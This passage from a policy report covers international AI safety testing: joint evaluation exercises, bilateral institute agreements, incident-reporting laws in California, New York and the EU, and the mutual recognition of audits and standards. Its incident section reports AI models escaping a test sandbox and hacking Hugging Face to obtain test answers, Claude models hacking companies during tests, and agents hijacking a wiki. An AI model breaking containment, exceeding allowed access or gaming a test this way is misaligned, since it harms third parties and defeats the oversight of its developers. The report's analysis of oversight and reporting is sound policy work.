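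The guidance document of July 2026 is more practical. It assumes that evaluators use existing tests, and it builds on an earlier NIST document, so American methods already have considerable influence on the common approach. Its main instructions follow the course of an evaluation:

1. Write down the purpose of the test and exactly what ability it should measure.
2. Score every model by the same criteria. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find the best that each can do.
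3. Use separate questions for practice and for the final result. A reasonable starting point is two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80 percent of the set for improving the prompts, and 20–30 percent for the reported score.
4. Record the settings, the provider and whether the model's safeguards were on.
5. Try a small run first, then run each question several times.
6. Check automated judges against human decisions on a representative sample.
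7. Keep full logs, and look through them for errors, cheating, and signs that the model knew it was in a test.

Following these instructions properly would have prevented or exposed most of the problems in the exercises. The third is difficult to follow in small tests, however. Keeping 30 percent of their 156 agent tasks for the final score would have left the members with 47 and increased the margin of error from about eight points to about 14. The Network acknowledges that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. Members would need larger sets of tasks, which is another reason to share the cost of writing them.

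The document explains how evaluators can check a judge but doesn't set a limit for acceptable disagreement, which matters because disagreement reached 41 percent in the agent exercise. The document also leaves agents for later, although they produced the most complicated problems.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each of the ten members did in each exercise. This gave them 29 records rather than 30, because the United States did not take part in the agent exercise.

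| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lead institutes ran the main tests and built the instruments for analysing them, with one possible exception. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* lists Japan as a leader of the agent exercise, alongside Singapore and the United Kingdom. Seah and colleagues do not, and Japan has no documented model runs in that exercise. If the Australian account is right, an institute can lead an exercise without running models.

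Kenya's part grew between the two later exercises. In the language exercise, its staff reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. For the agent exercise, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools the agents would use. Other members translated these tasks into their own languages. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa, a mobile payment service widely used in Kenya, with Airtel Money.

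The Kenyan staff found weaknesses that an outsider might have missed. The safer of the two agents, for example, agreed to share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own method. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise, only Kenya did not also run models.

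Canada's position was similar. It handled Farsi translation and review and helped analyse the hacking tests, but it has no documented model runs. Canada is a rich country, so lack of money does not fully explain who runs the models.

But Kenya starts from a weaker position. Segun, Adams and colleagues wrote in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya was already a member of the Network. Adan and colleagues do credit Kenya's institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but found no public record of it having its own computing power.

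### Does it matter who runs the tests?

Adan and colleagues point out that in the agent exercise the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best able to notice errors in these languages had little control over the judges. India is not a member of the Network, so Canada's institute reviewed the Telugu answers and Singapore's reviewed the Hindi ones. In Kiswahili, the judges disagreed with Kenya's reviewers in nearly 40 percent of cases.

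The language exercise suggests that this lack of control did not cause the errors, and Adan and colleagues do not claim that it did. The judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, although Japan helped to lead the exercise and ran its own tests. Kiswahili was among the four languages with the least disagreement, at 5 percent or below. Judges may do badly for many reasons, including a shortage of training data in a language and the difficulty of the tasks.

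The records are also limited because a report may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a missing role does not prove that an institute did nothing. The report on the pilot, for example, names only its three leaders. The documents also cannot show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models. Either may have preferred to specialise in languages and analysis, which would be a sensible division of labour. Three researchers coded each case and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they did not publish how often they had disagreed.

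Their conditions for fair participation do not depend on what caused the current arrangement. The table shows how these conditions apply to Kenya's role in the agent exercise.

| Condition for each participant | Kenya in the agent exercise |
|---|---|
| Leads at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring | Partly met: it wrote tasks but did not set the scoring |
| Has direct access to models and computing power | Not met: there is no record of Kenya running tests |
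| Has written terms of access that last several years | Not shown in public documents |
| Can test for local risks, with automated judges checked in its language | Partly met: it added local tasks, but the judges were unreliable in Kiswahili |
| May publish separately and keep using the datasets and tools | Partly met: its staff were co-authors, but had no documented right to reuse the material |

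Direct access is the most useful of these for improving the results. If Kenya had rerun the Kiswahili tests itself, the Network would have had a second measurement to compare with Singapore's, as it did for mathematics in the pilot. The cost of rerunning them would probably be modest, since there were only 156 tasks per language and one of the two agents was a small open model.

In the language exercise, however, the members found that using the same software and prompts made joint testing faster, and a single lead institute makes that easier to arrange. They could keep that speed by having the lead run every test once and having each participant independently repeat a sample. If each participant controlled the scoring of some tasks, a common scale would be harder to maintain, so participants would need to publish their criteria and let others rescore the same answers.

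### Effects on releases and rules

None of the three reports mentions a developer delaying, changing or cancelling a release because of the results, and the members did not design the exercises to have that effect. The models in the pilot and the language exercise were already public when the institutes tested them. In the summary of the language exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that any system was safe or suitable for release.

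Hiding which model received which score also limits how others can use the results. A hospital choosing a chatbot for Kiswahili speakers could learn from Vij and colleagues that the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points on some harms, but not which one was safer. The case for anonymity seems weak when the models are open-weight and the purpose is to help people use AI with confidence, although anonymity may make developers and governments more willing to take part. Developers may have received the details privately, and the report advises them, for example, to test safeguards in every language a model officially supports.

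The joint tests have had no documented effect on rules either. If anything, rules have influenced the Network, whose 2026 guidance cites the evaluation requirements in the EU's code of practice.

The EU AI Office could change this, because its legal proceedings can draw on what its staff learned from the joint tests. Its staff ran some of the hacking tests in 2025, a year before the office's enforcement powers took effect. A company facing a fine would have good reason to search the evidence against it for a faulty file, an unsuitable temperature setting or a judge model whose scores nobody had checked.

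## How do authorities share staff, confidential findings and incident warnings?

Members of the Network ran their joint tests mostly on models that anyone could download. Governments are more guarded about unreleased models and unfixed weaknesses, and they share findings about them mainly through non-binding bilateral agreements.

Authorities share incident warnings even less reliably. California and the EU require developers to report some incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, but none of the three has to share those reports with another country. In July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, the public first heard about it from the victim.

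### The agreement between Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. They agreed to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, to share information about models' capabilities and risks, and to explore exchanging staff. The memorandum is not legally binding, so either country's AI safety institute can withhold a finding from the other.

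The two governments' institutes did more joint testing than the governments had promised. In November 2024 they published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both had examined before its release. They did the same for OpenAI's o1 a month later. Each institute ran its own tests, so the developers received two sets of findings. In 2025 both institutes also looked for weaknesses in the two companies' safeguards, and the companies fixed some of those the institutes found. There is much less public evidence of staff exchanges than of joint testing.

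The memorandum still seems to operate in practice. A wider technology deal in September 2025 renewed the partnership between the institutes and again mentioned exchanging staff. The United States suspended work on that deal in December 2025 over a trade dispute, but the testing relationship seems to have survived into October 2026.

A bigger risk to the arrangement may be that CAISI is no longer the American agency that learns most. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They found it unclear whether the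 framework would connect to CAISI's own testing. If it does not, UK AISI could have a good relationship with CAISI and still miss what other American agencies know.

### Later agreements

Britain made a similar agreement with Canada in May 2024, covering shared expertise, secondments and computing power. In November 2024 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Singapore on research, testing and standards. The British and Singaporean institutes then led two of the Network's exercises together, although they might have done so without the agreement.

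In November 2024, the European Commission also agreed with Singapore to exchange information and test general-purpose models together. This arrangement links a regulator to an institute without legal powers. Singapore's institute might learn something from a developer in confidence that the EU AI Office could use to fine that developer, a problem that mostly doesn't arise under the British agreements. An institute that shares findings with a regulator needs to agree with it beforehand on whether it may use them in enforcement.

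Agreements between two authorities are quick to make, and each side can choose a partner it trusts. But connecting all ten members of the Network this way would take 45 agreements. A country with few partners, such as Kenya, would have to rely on others to pass findings on, and the original source may not allow that.

### What stops an institute from passing on a finding

Institutes test unreleased models on terms agreed with the developer, which may prevent them from sharing the results. The simplest remedy is a clause in which the developer consents in advance to sharing with named recipients for named purposes. When NIST announced its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it said that the American institute, now CAISI, would work closely with UK AISI in giving the companies feedback. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and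 colleagues. A standard consent clause in all five agreements would cover most of the leading American developers and could allow wider sharing when a finding shows immediate danger.

Trade-secret law applies even without a contract. An American federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can face prosecution, and Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential business information and source code. Institutes can still share redacted summaries that describe a dangerous ability, its severity and their confidence in the result, but leave out how the model works.

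Partners can often guess which company a redacted summary describes, because so few companies develop frontier models. Redaction may also make a summary hard to interpret if it removes the test settings, because scores depend heavily on them.

Classification is harder to get around. The June 2026 executive order classifies even the process for designating "covered frontier models". Intelligence agencies generally expect a recipient to ask before passing their material to a third country. Institutes can respond with tiered access, in which security-cleared staff in a few countries see the full finding and other partners get a version with the classified parts removed. Britain's planned limits on international sharing could deny four Network members even the redacted version.

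The details of an unfixed weakness can help an attacker, so security researchers first tell whoever can fix the problem, then those who need to defend themselves, then the public. OpenAI (2026) followed roughly this order after the July incident. By 21 July it had told a software vendor about a flaw in the vendor's product, and it named the product publicly a week later. Encryption protects a warning in transit, but each additional recipient could leak it. The first warning to partners should therefore describe what to look for and leave out instructions for reproducing the problem.

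### What developers have to report

Voluntary agreements cover what institutes find themselves, but authorities depend mostly on developers to report incidents inside their companies. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, and New York with its RAISE Act.

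| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A "critical safety incident": three kinds that involve actual harm, and one in which a model deceives its developer | The same definition | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment |
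| Who is told | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code of practice |
| May the recipient tell a foreign authority? | No express power; it may tell the federal government | Seems to follow California | Yes, if a confidentiality arrangement is in place |

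New York allows a fifth of California's time, but for the same small set of events. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, show how small it is. Of the four kinds of incident, three require harm that has already happened, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires all of the following:

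- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.
- It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

A company often cannot know whether all of this is true until it has investigated, and outsiders cannot judge without a report. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, because reporting is meant to produce that information. Even when a report is compulsory, the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

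The European definition also depends on harm, and DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, noted that many of its terms are vague or undefined. The code of practice is clearer. Its signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. The Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

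The EU has the clearest route for warning a foreign government. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of third countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. Britain or the United States might therefore have to name a regulator to receive the information, or persuade the Commission to read the phrase broadly.

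California's emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A warning from California would therefore normally reach the UK through US federal officials, if they decided to forward it. Some state laws are stricter about sharing what states learn from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena criticise these limits and give the example of a report that an Illinois agency could not pass on.

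### Shared definitions and the OECD's categories

New York adopted California's definition when it revised the RAISE Act after passage. Illinois uses the same wording in a law that takes effect in January 2027. A company can therefore use one internal test for all three states, and the states can compare the reports they receive. But all three will miss the same events, which is also the drawback of copying an evaluation.

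The states could still reduce this problem through how they apply the definition. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that California's early decisions, including how it sorts incident information, will shape how it manages risk for years. They also want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

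The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a broader set of categories. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. The OECD has separate categories for serious incidents and serious hazards, and uses "AI disaster" for an incident that seriously disrupts a community beyond its ability to cope.

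In 2025 the OECD introduced a common reporting format for AI incidents. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, include the harm, the people affected and the system involved. Using the format is voluntary, and it sets no deadlines. It is mainly useful because it gives authorities comparable records, so a regulator in Brussels and an institute in Tokyo can tell whether they are seeing the same problem.

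The hazard category is the most useful addition for early warning. American and European reporting duties mostly begin after harm, when the authorities may already have heard from the victims. If governments required brief, confidential reports of serious hazards, they would also learn about near misses. They would receive more false alarms too and need staff to sort them.

### The Hugging Face incident

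In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Hugging Face detected the later intrusion itself and had begun containing it by the time the two companies' security teams made contact. It announced the breach on 16 July without naming the source, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

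| Who might need to know | Legal duty under the AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | None | It detected the breach itself |
| The software vendor and owners of other affected accounts | None | OpenAI contacted them directly |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, if the event met the definition | California said that it did not |
| New York | None until January 2027 | Not applicable |
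| EU AI Office | Disputed | OpenAI told the Commission informally before the incident became public |
| Safety institutes in other countries | None | Any notice would have been voluntary |

Communication first broke down inside OpenAI. If the 27 June alert had counted as a reportable event, the deadline for reporting it would have been 30 June in New York (72 hours), 2 July under the European code (five days) and 12 July in California (15 days), all before Hugging Face's announcement. But at that point the activity was a hazard in the OECD's sense, and none of these rules clearly requires a developer to report a hazard. A report might have led someone outside the company to ask why the test was still running.

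The second break came from California's definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the models' behavior counted as deception, because they may simply have used every available means to complete the task. The increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials also concluded the breach fell below the reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto his broader bill in 2024. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

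California's attorney general then used other powers, opening an investigation in September and subpoenaing OpenAI for details of its security, Duball reported on 2 October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November the attorney general sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A subpoena can obtain far more than a short incident report, but this one came more than two months after the breach. The threat of a lawsuit may also make companies more careful about what they volunteer.

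On 31 July, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of incidents before these became public, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. Anthropic had just disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that an early warning about OpenAI's case would have helped other developers, who could have checked their own tests for the same behaviour. But the AI Act did not require the Commission to send one.

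Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach under European law. The duty applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never intended to release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which would strengthen the case for reporting if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market.

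The EU AI Office eventually sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. The Office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It could not have backed such a request with a fine in July, before its enforcement powers began.

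OpenAI filed a formal report with the Commission on another incident, after outside researchers found that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there. The Commission would not tell reporters when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". The company had filed no formal report on a third incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv for its article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI thus briefed the Commission informally on one incident, reported another formally and filed no formal report on the third, and the legal status of all three was unclear.

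OpenAI has since disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October, the US government's Super Intelligence Force assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident-reporting mechanisms (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). If these mechanisms bring reports to one federal office, foreign governments would at least know which office to contact.

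### What cyber-response teams do differently

Computer security had a similar problem in 1988, when a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines and nobody had the job of coordinating the response. Within weeks, the US government funded a response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Other countries set up their own teams, and in 1990 several teams formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), whose members still exchange warnings.

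AI authorities could use the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity teams use to mark information, almost unchanged. The sender labels a warning red, amber, green or clear to show how far the recipient may pass it on. Red is for the named recipients only, and clear has no limits. The labels do not override secrecy laws, but they spare the two sides from negotiating terms for every message. An AI institute could send an amber warning to a partner, which could share it with the national agencies that need it but not with the press.

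Reporting in stages would also help. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, an organisation that suffers a significant incident sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. The early warning can be short and tentative. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar approach for AI when preparing a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. A developer would then not have to decide on the first day whether its model had "deceived" anyone.

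NIS2 also requires the national authority or response team that receives an incident report to inform the other affected member states and the EU's cybersecurity agency if the incident affects two or more member states. AI laws could include the same duty, at least among governments with confidentiality arrangements. In the Hugging Face case, such a duty would have given the Commission a reason to contact other governments as soon as OpenAI briefed it.

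Some features of response teams carry over less well to AI. A response team can often send out a software fix that everyone can install, but only the developer can retrain a closed model or change its own testing. Organisations under attack also have a reason to call a response team, because they want help, while an AI company whose own model caused the damage may expect mainly blame. The company is therefore more likely to need a legal duty to report or some protection for reporting promptly.

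Response teams, however, take reports from victims, researchers and software vendors as well as from the organisation at fault. Hugging Face spotted the July breach on its own systems, and outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki. An AI incident office that accepted reports only from developers would have no regular way to receive reports from either.

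## Can one regulator accept another's tests and paperwork?

A frontier developer can already use most of the same safety report in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. Accepting another authority's test results is harder, because institutes have not settled how to test. The Network's members cannot yet recognize one another's approvals, because none of them formally approves frontier models before release.

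### Five steps and the legal powers they need

Each step below requires authorities to rely on one another more than the step before.

| Step | What the authorities do | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Define terms such as "frontier model" in the same way | None, unless the definition is in a statute |
| Common standards | Agree on how to run a test or manage a risk | None to recommend a standard; a law or a regulator's decision to make it binding |
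| Common reporting forms | Ask developers the same questions | None for a voluntary form; power to demand information for a compulsory one |
| Acceptance of test results | Use another authority's result but reach their own conclusion | Permission to share the result and, where the law requires a test, a rule that lets a foreign one count |
| Mutual recognition | Treat another authority's approval as their own | Power on both sides to approve or refuse, and usually a treaty or statute that allows reliance on a foreign decision |

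A test result is a finding about a model, while an approval is a decision that the model meets a legal standard. UK AISI can tell CAISI how many hours its experts needed to break a model's safeguards, and CAISI can use that finding. But UK AISI cannot permit or forbid a release, so it has no approval for CAISI to recognise.

Even the regulators do not issue approvals for frontier models. The EU AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the developer does not need the office's permission to release it. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before operating in the state, but it covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models.

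The AI Act provides for something close to mutual recognition, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Some of these systems need an independent assessment before sale, and Article 39 allows assessors from outside the EU to do it if their country has an agreement with the EU.

Governments could save money without taking the last step, because accepting another institute's results already spares them the cost of running the same tests.

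### Which standards exist for frontier AI

The EU's code of practice is probably the most detailed common standard for frontier developers. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 stakeholders contributed, according to ICAEW (2025), a professional body for accountants. Andrews wrote in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways would have. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, so the leading American developers already prepare documents that authorities elsewhere could ask to see.

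The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the European Commission has accepted as faithfully reflecting the law. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it complies unless they have evidence otherwise. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the first harmonised standards for the AI Act. The Commission expected them to publish these in 2026, and would then review them before they could take legal effect. But the Commission says these standards cover high-risk systems, so they don't give a frontier developer this presumption for its models.

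ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An independent certifier can check a company against it, and the certificate means the same thing in every country. It shows that the company has a process for handling risks, but it doesn't show that a particular model is hard to misuse.

ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories of all kinds, may be more useful to the institutes. An accreditation body uses it to check that a laboratory can carry out a specific test competently, and accreditation bodies in many countries accept one another's checks. An institute could seek accreditation for a frontier AI test, but the assessors would need a settled method to check the institute's work against.

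Companies may also write standards themselves. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the self-regulatory body for American brokers and investment firms, which answers to a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, that approves its rules. If the AI body had no similar supervision, a government that accepted its verdicts would be relying on the companies the government is meant to oversee.

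### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. Its voluntary code of conduct asks developers to take 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on their systems. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire based on the code, and it publishes companies' answers in full.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 organisations had submitted reports by late November 2025, nine of them Japanese and seven American. They ranged from model developers to telecommunications companies, and three had fewer than ten employees. The reports were between 9 and 60 pages long. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and only one concentrated on models. A regulator could learn from the reports how companies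 organise their safety work but could hardly use them to compare two models.

The OECD released a revised version on 28 May 2026. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, which makes it easier to count how many companies follow a practice. The new version also distinguishes companies that develop models from those that build applications or use them, and covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, had pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). Anthropic and Google were not on the list, although both had committed to the first round (Digital Policy Alert, *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*). The OECD received 31 reports between June and September (OECD, *Inside AI risk management*). Its next analysis will use reports received by 15 January 2027.

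A regulator cannot safely rely on these reports without further checks. According to the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD confirms that a company is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but does not verify the answers. The OECD also warns that listing a company does not certify compliance with the code of conduct. It can remove a company whose conduct contradicts its report, but would probably have to learn of the contradiction from someone else. Bogen and colleagues recommended stronger verification.

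The questionnaire overlaps only partly with European law. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the 2026 version with the AI Act and the code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that EU requirements covered 80 percent of the questions and aligned strongly or partially with 58 percent of those, or about 46 percent of all the questions. A company can therefore take much of its Hiroshima report from its EU documents, but it would have to add a lot to a Hiroshima report before the EU AI Office could use it.

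### One safety report under four sets of rules

California, New York and Illinois have adopted the same core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the laws reach any developer whose models people in these states can use. In practice, that includes every major frontier developer.

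The table compares what a large developer has to produce under these laws and under the EU code.

| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide safety framework | Full version goes to the EU AI Office | Published; covers ten topics | Same ten topics | Same ten topics, from January 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Full version goes to the EU AI Office | Published, with summaries of risk assessments | Same as California | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
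| Independent check | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions | None, but the developer must describe its use of outside assessors | Same as California | Annual audit of compliance, from January 2028 |
| Registration | Notice when a model reaches the computing threshold | None | Every two years | Every year |

New York's requirements closely match California's because New York rewrote its law in March 2026. The two states' frameworks and model reports are now identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

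Suppose a large developer has written a full safety report on a new model for the EU AI Office and wants to use the same report in the three states.

| Part of the EU report | Can the developer reuse it in the states? |
|---|---|
| Description of the model and its uses | Yes, after adding any missing details, such as supported languages |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes, as a summary |
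| Tests for loss of human control | Yes, as a summary |
| Tests for cyberattacks | Partly; the states count attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Tests for harmful manipulation | Mostly unnecessary, because the states do not list this as a catastrophic risk |
| Work by outside evaluators | Yes; the states require a summary of how far such evaluators were involved |
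| Trade secrets and security details | The developer may remove them if it explains why and keeps the original for five years |

The developer could publish a single document for all three states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer include the required information in a larger document, such as the "system card" that companies often release with a model. New York and Illinois also allow this, but Illinois would also require the risk summaries in machine-readable form.

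Reusing a state report in the EU works less well. A report written only for California could leave out the risks of manipulation and of helping human hackers, and it would summarize results that the EU AI Office expects in detail.

Sharing one text also means that a single careless sentence could bring three lawsuits. All three states penalise materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A cautious company might therefore publish only what each law requires, which would make the shared report less useful to foreign authorities.

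### What the Illinois audit covers

The broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 included annual audits, but legislators left them out of SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Illinois became the first state to require them.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

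The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit mainly checks whether it did. The auditor does not have to test the model or judge whether the company's danger thresholds are appropriate. Authorities elsewhere could use the audit as evidence that a company follows its procedures, but it would not replace the outside model evaluation that the EU code calls for.

### Whether a federal standard can count

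SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of California's, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses this route must declare it, and it breaks state law if it then fails to meet the federal standard. It must still publish its framework and model reports under California's rules.

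New York's provision is similar. The Illinois provision covers more, as Wilson Sonsini pointed out, because a qualifying federal standard can replace the developer's duties under the whole Act. But it is harder for a federal standard to qualify in Illinois, because it must also match the state's requirements on catastrophic risk and independent audits.

A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license "independent verification organisations" to audit large frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Under a licensing system, foreign authorities could question a public body about an auditor's competence, which they cannot do under the Illinois system.

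All three states' provisions refer to federal standards, not foreign ones, so a developer could not use them to meet a state duty by complying with the EU code, however similar the requirements are.

### Aviation and the loss of trust after the 737 MAX

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, and its EU counterpart, EASA, must each approve a new aircraft design before airlines they oversee can fly it. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the manufacturer's home authority examines the design in full and the other authority validates its decision, concentrating on new technology and on points where the two sets of rules differ. The validating authority accepts many minor changes, and some standard parts, without its own technical review.

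A joint board supervises the arrangement, and each side can examine how the other works. Either can still act alone if it sees an urgent danger.

EASA validated the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's work, and the FAA had relied heavily on Boeing's self-certification. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the certification and concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made its effects hard to recognise. EASA had therefore relied on a judgment the FAA made without fully understanding the system.

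After the second crash, EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did. EASA insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself, reviewed flight controls beyond MCAS and flew its own tests. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later with some different conditions. For example, it explicitly allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and temporarily barred some high-precision approaches.

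The agreement survived, but EASA now does more of its own checking on new Boeing designs. Because EASA had the right to refuse, it did not have to accept the FAA's view of when the aircraft was safe again. But that right had not protected passengers in the four months between the crashes, because EASA did not yet know of a reason to use it.

### Medicines

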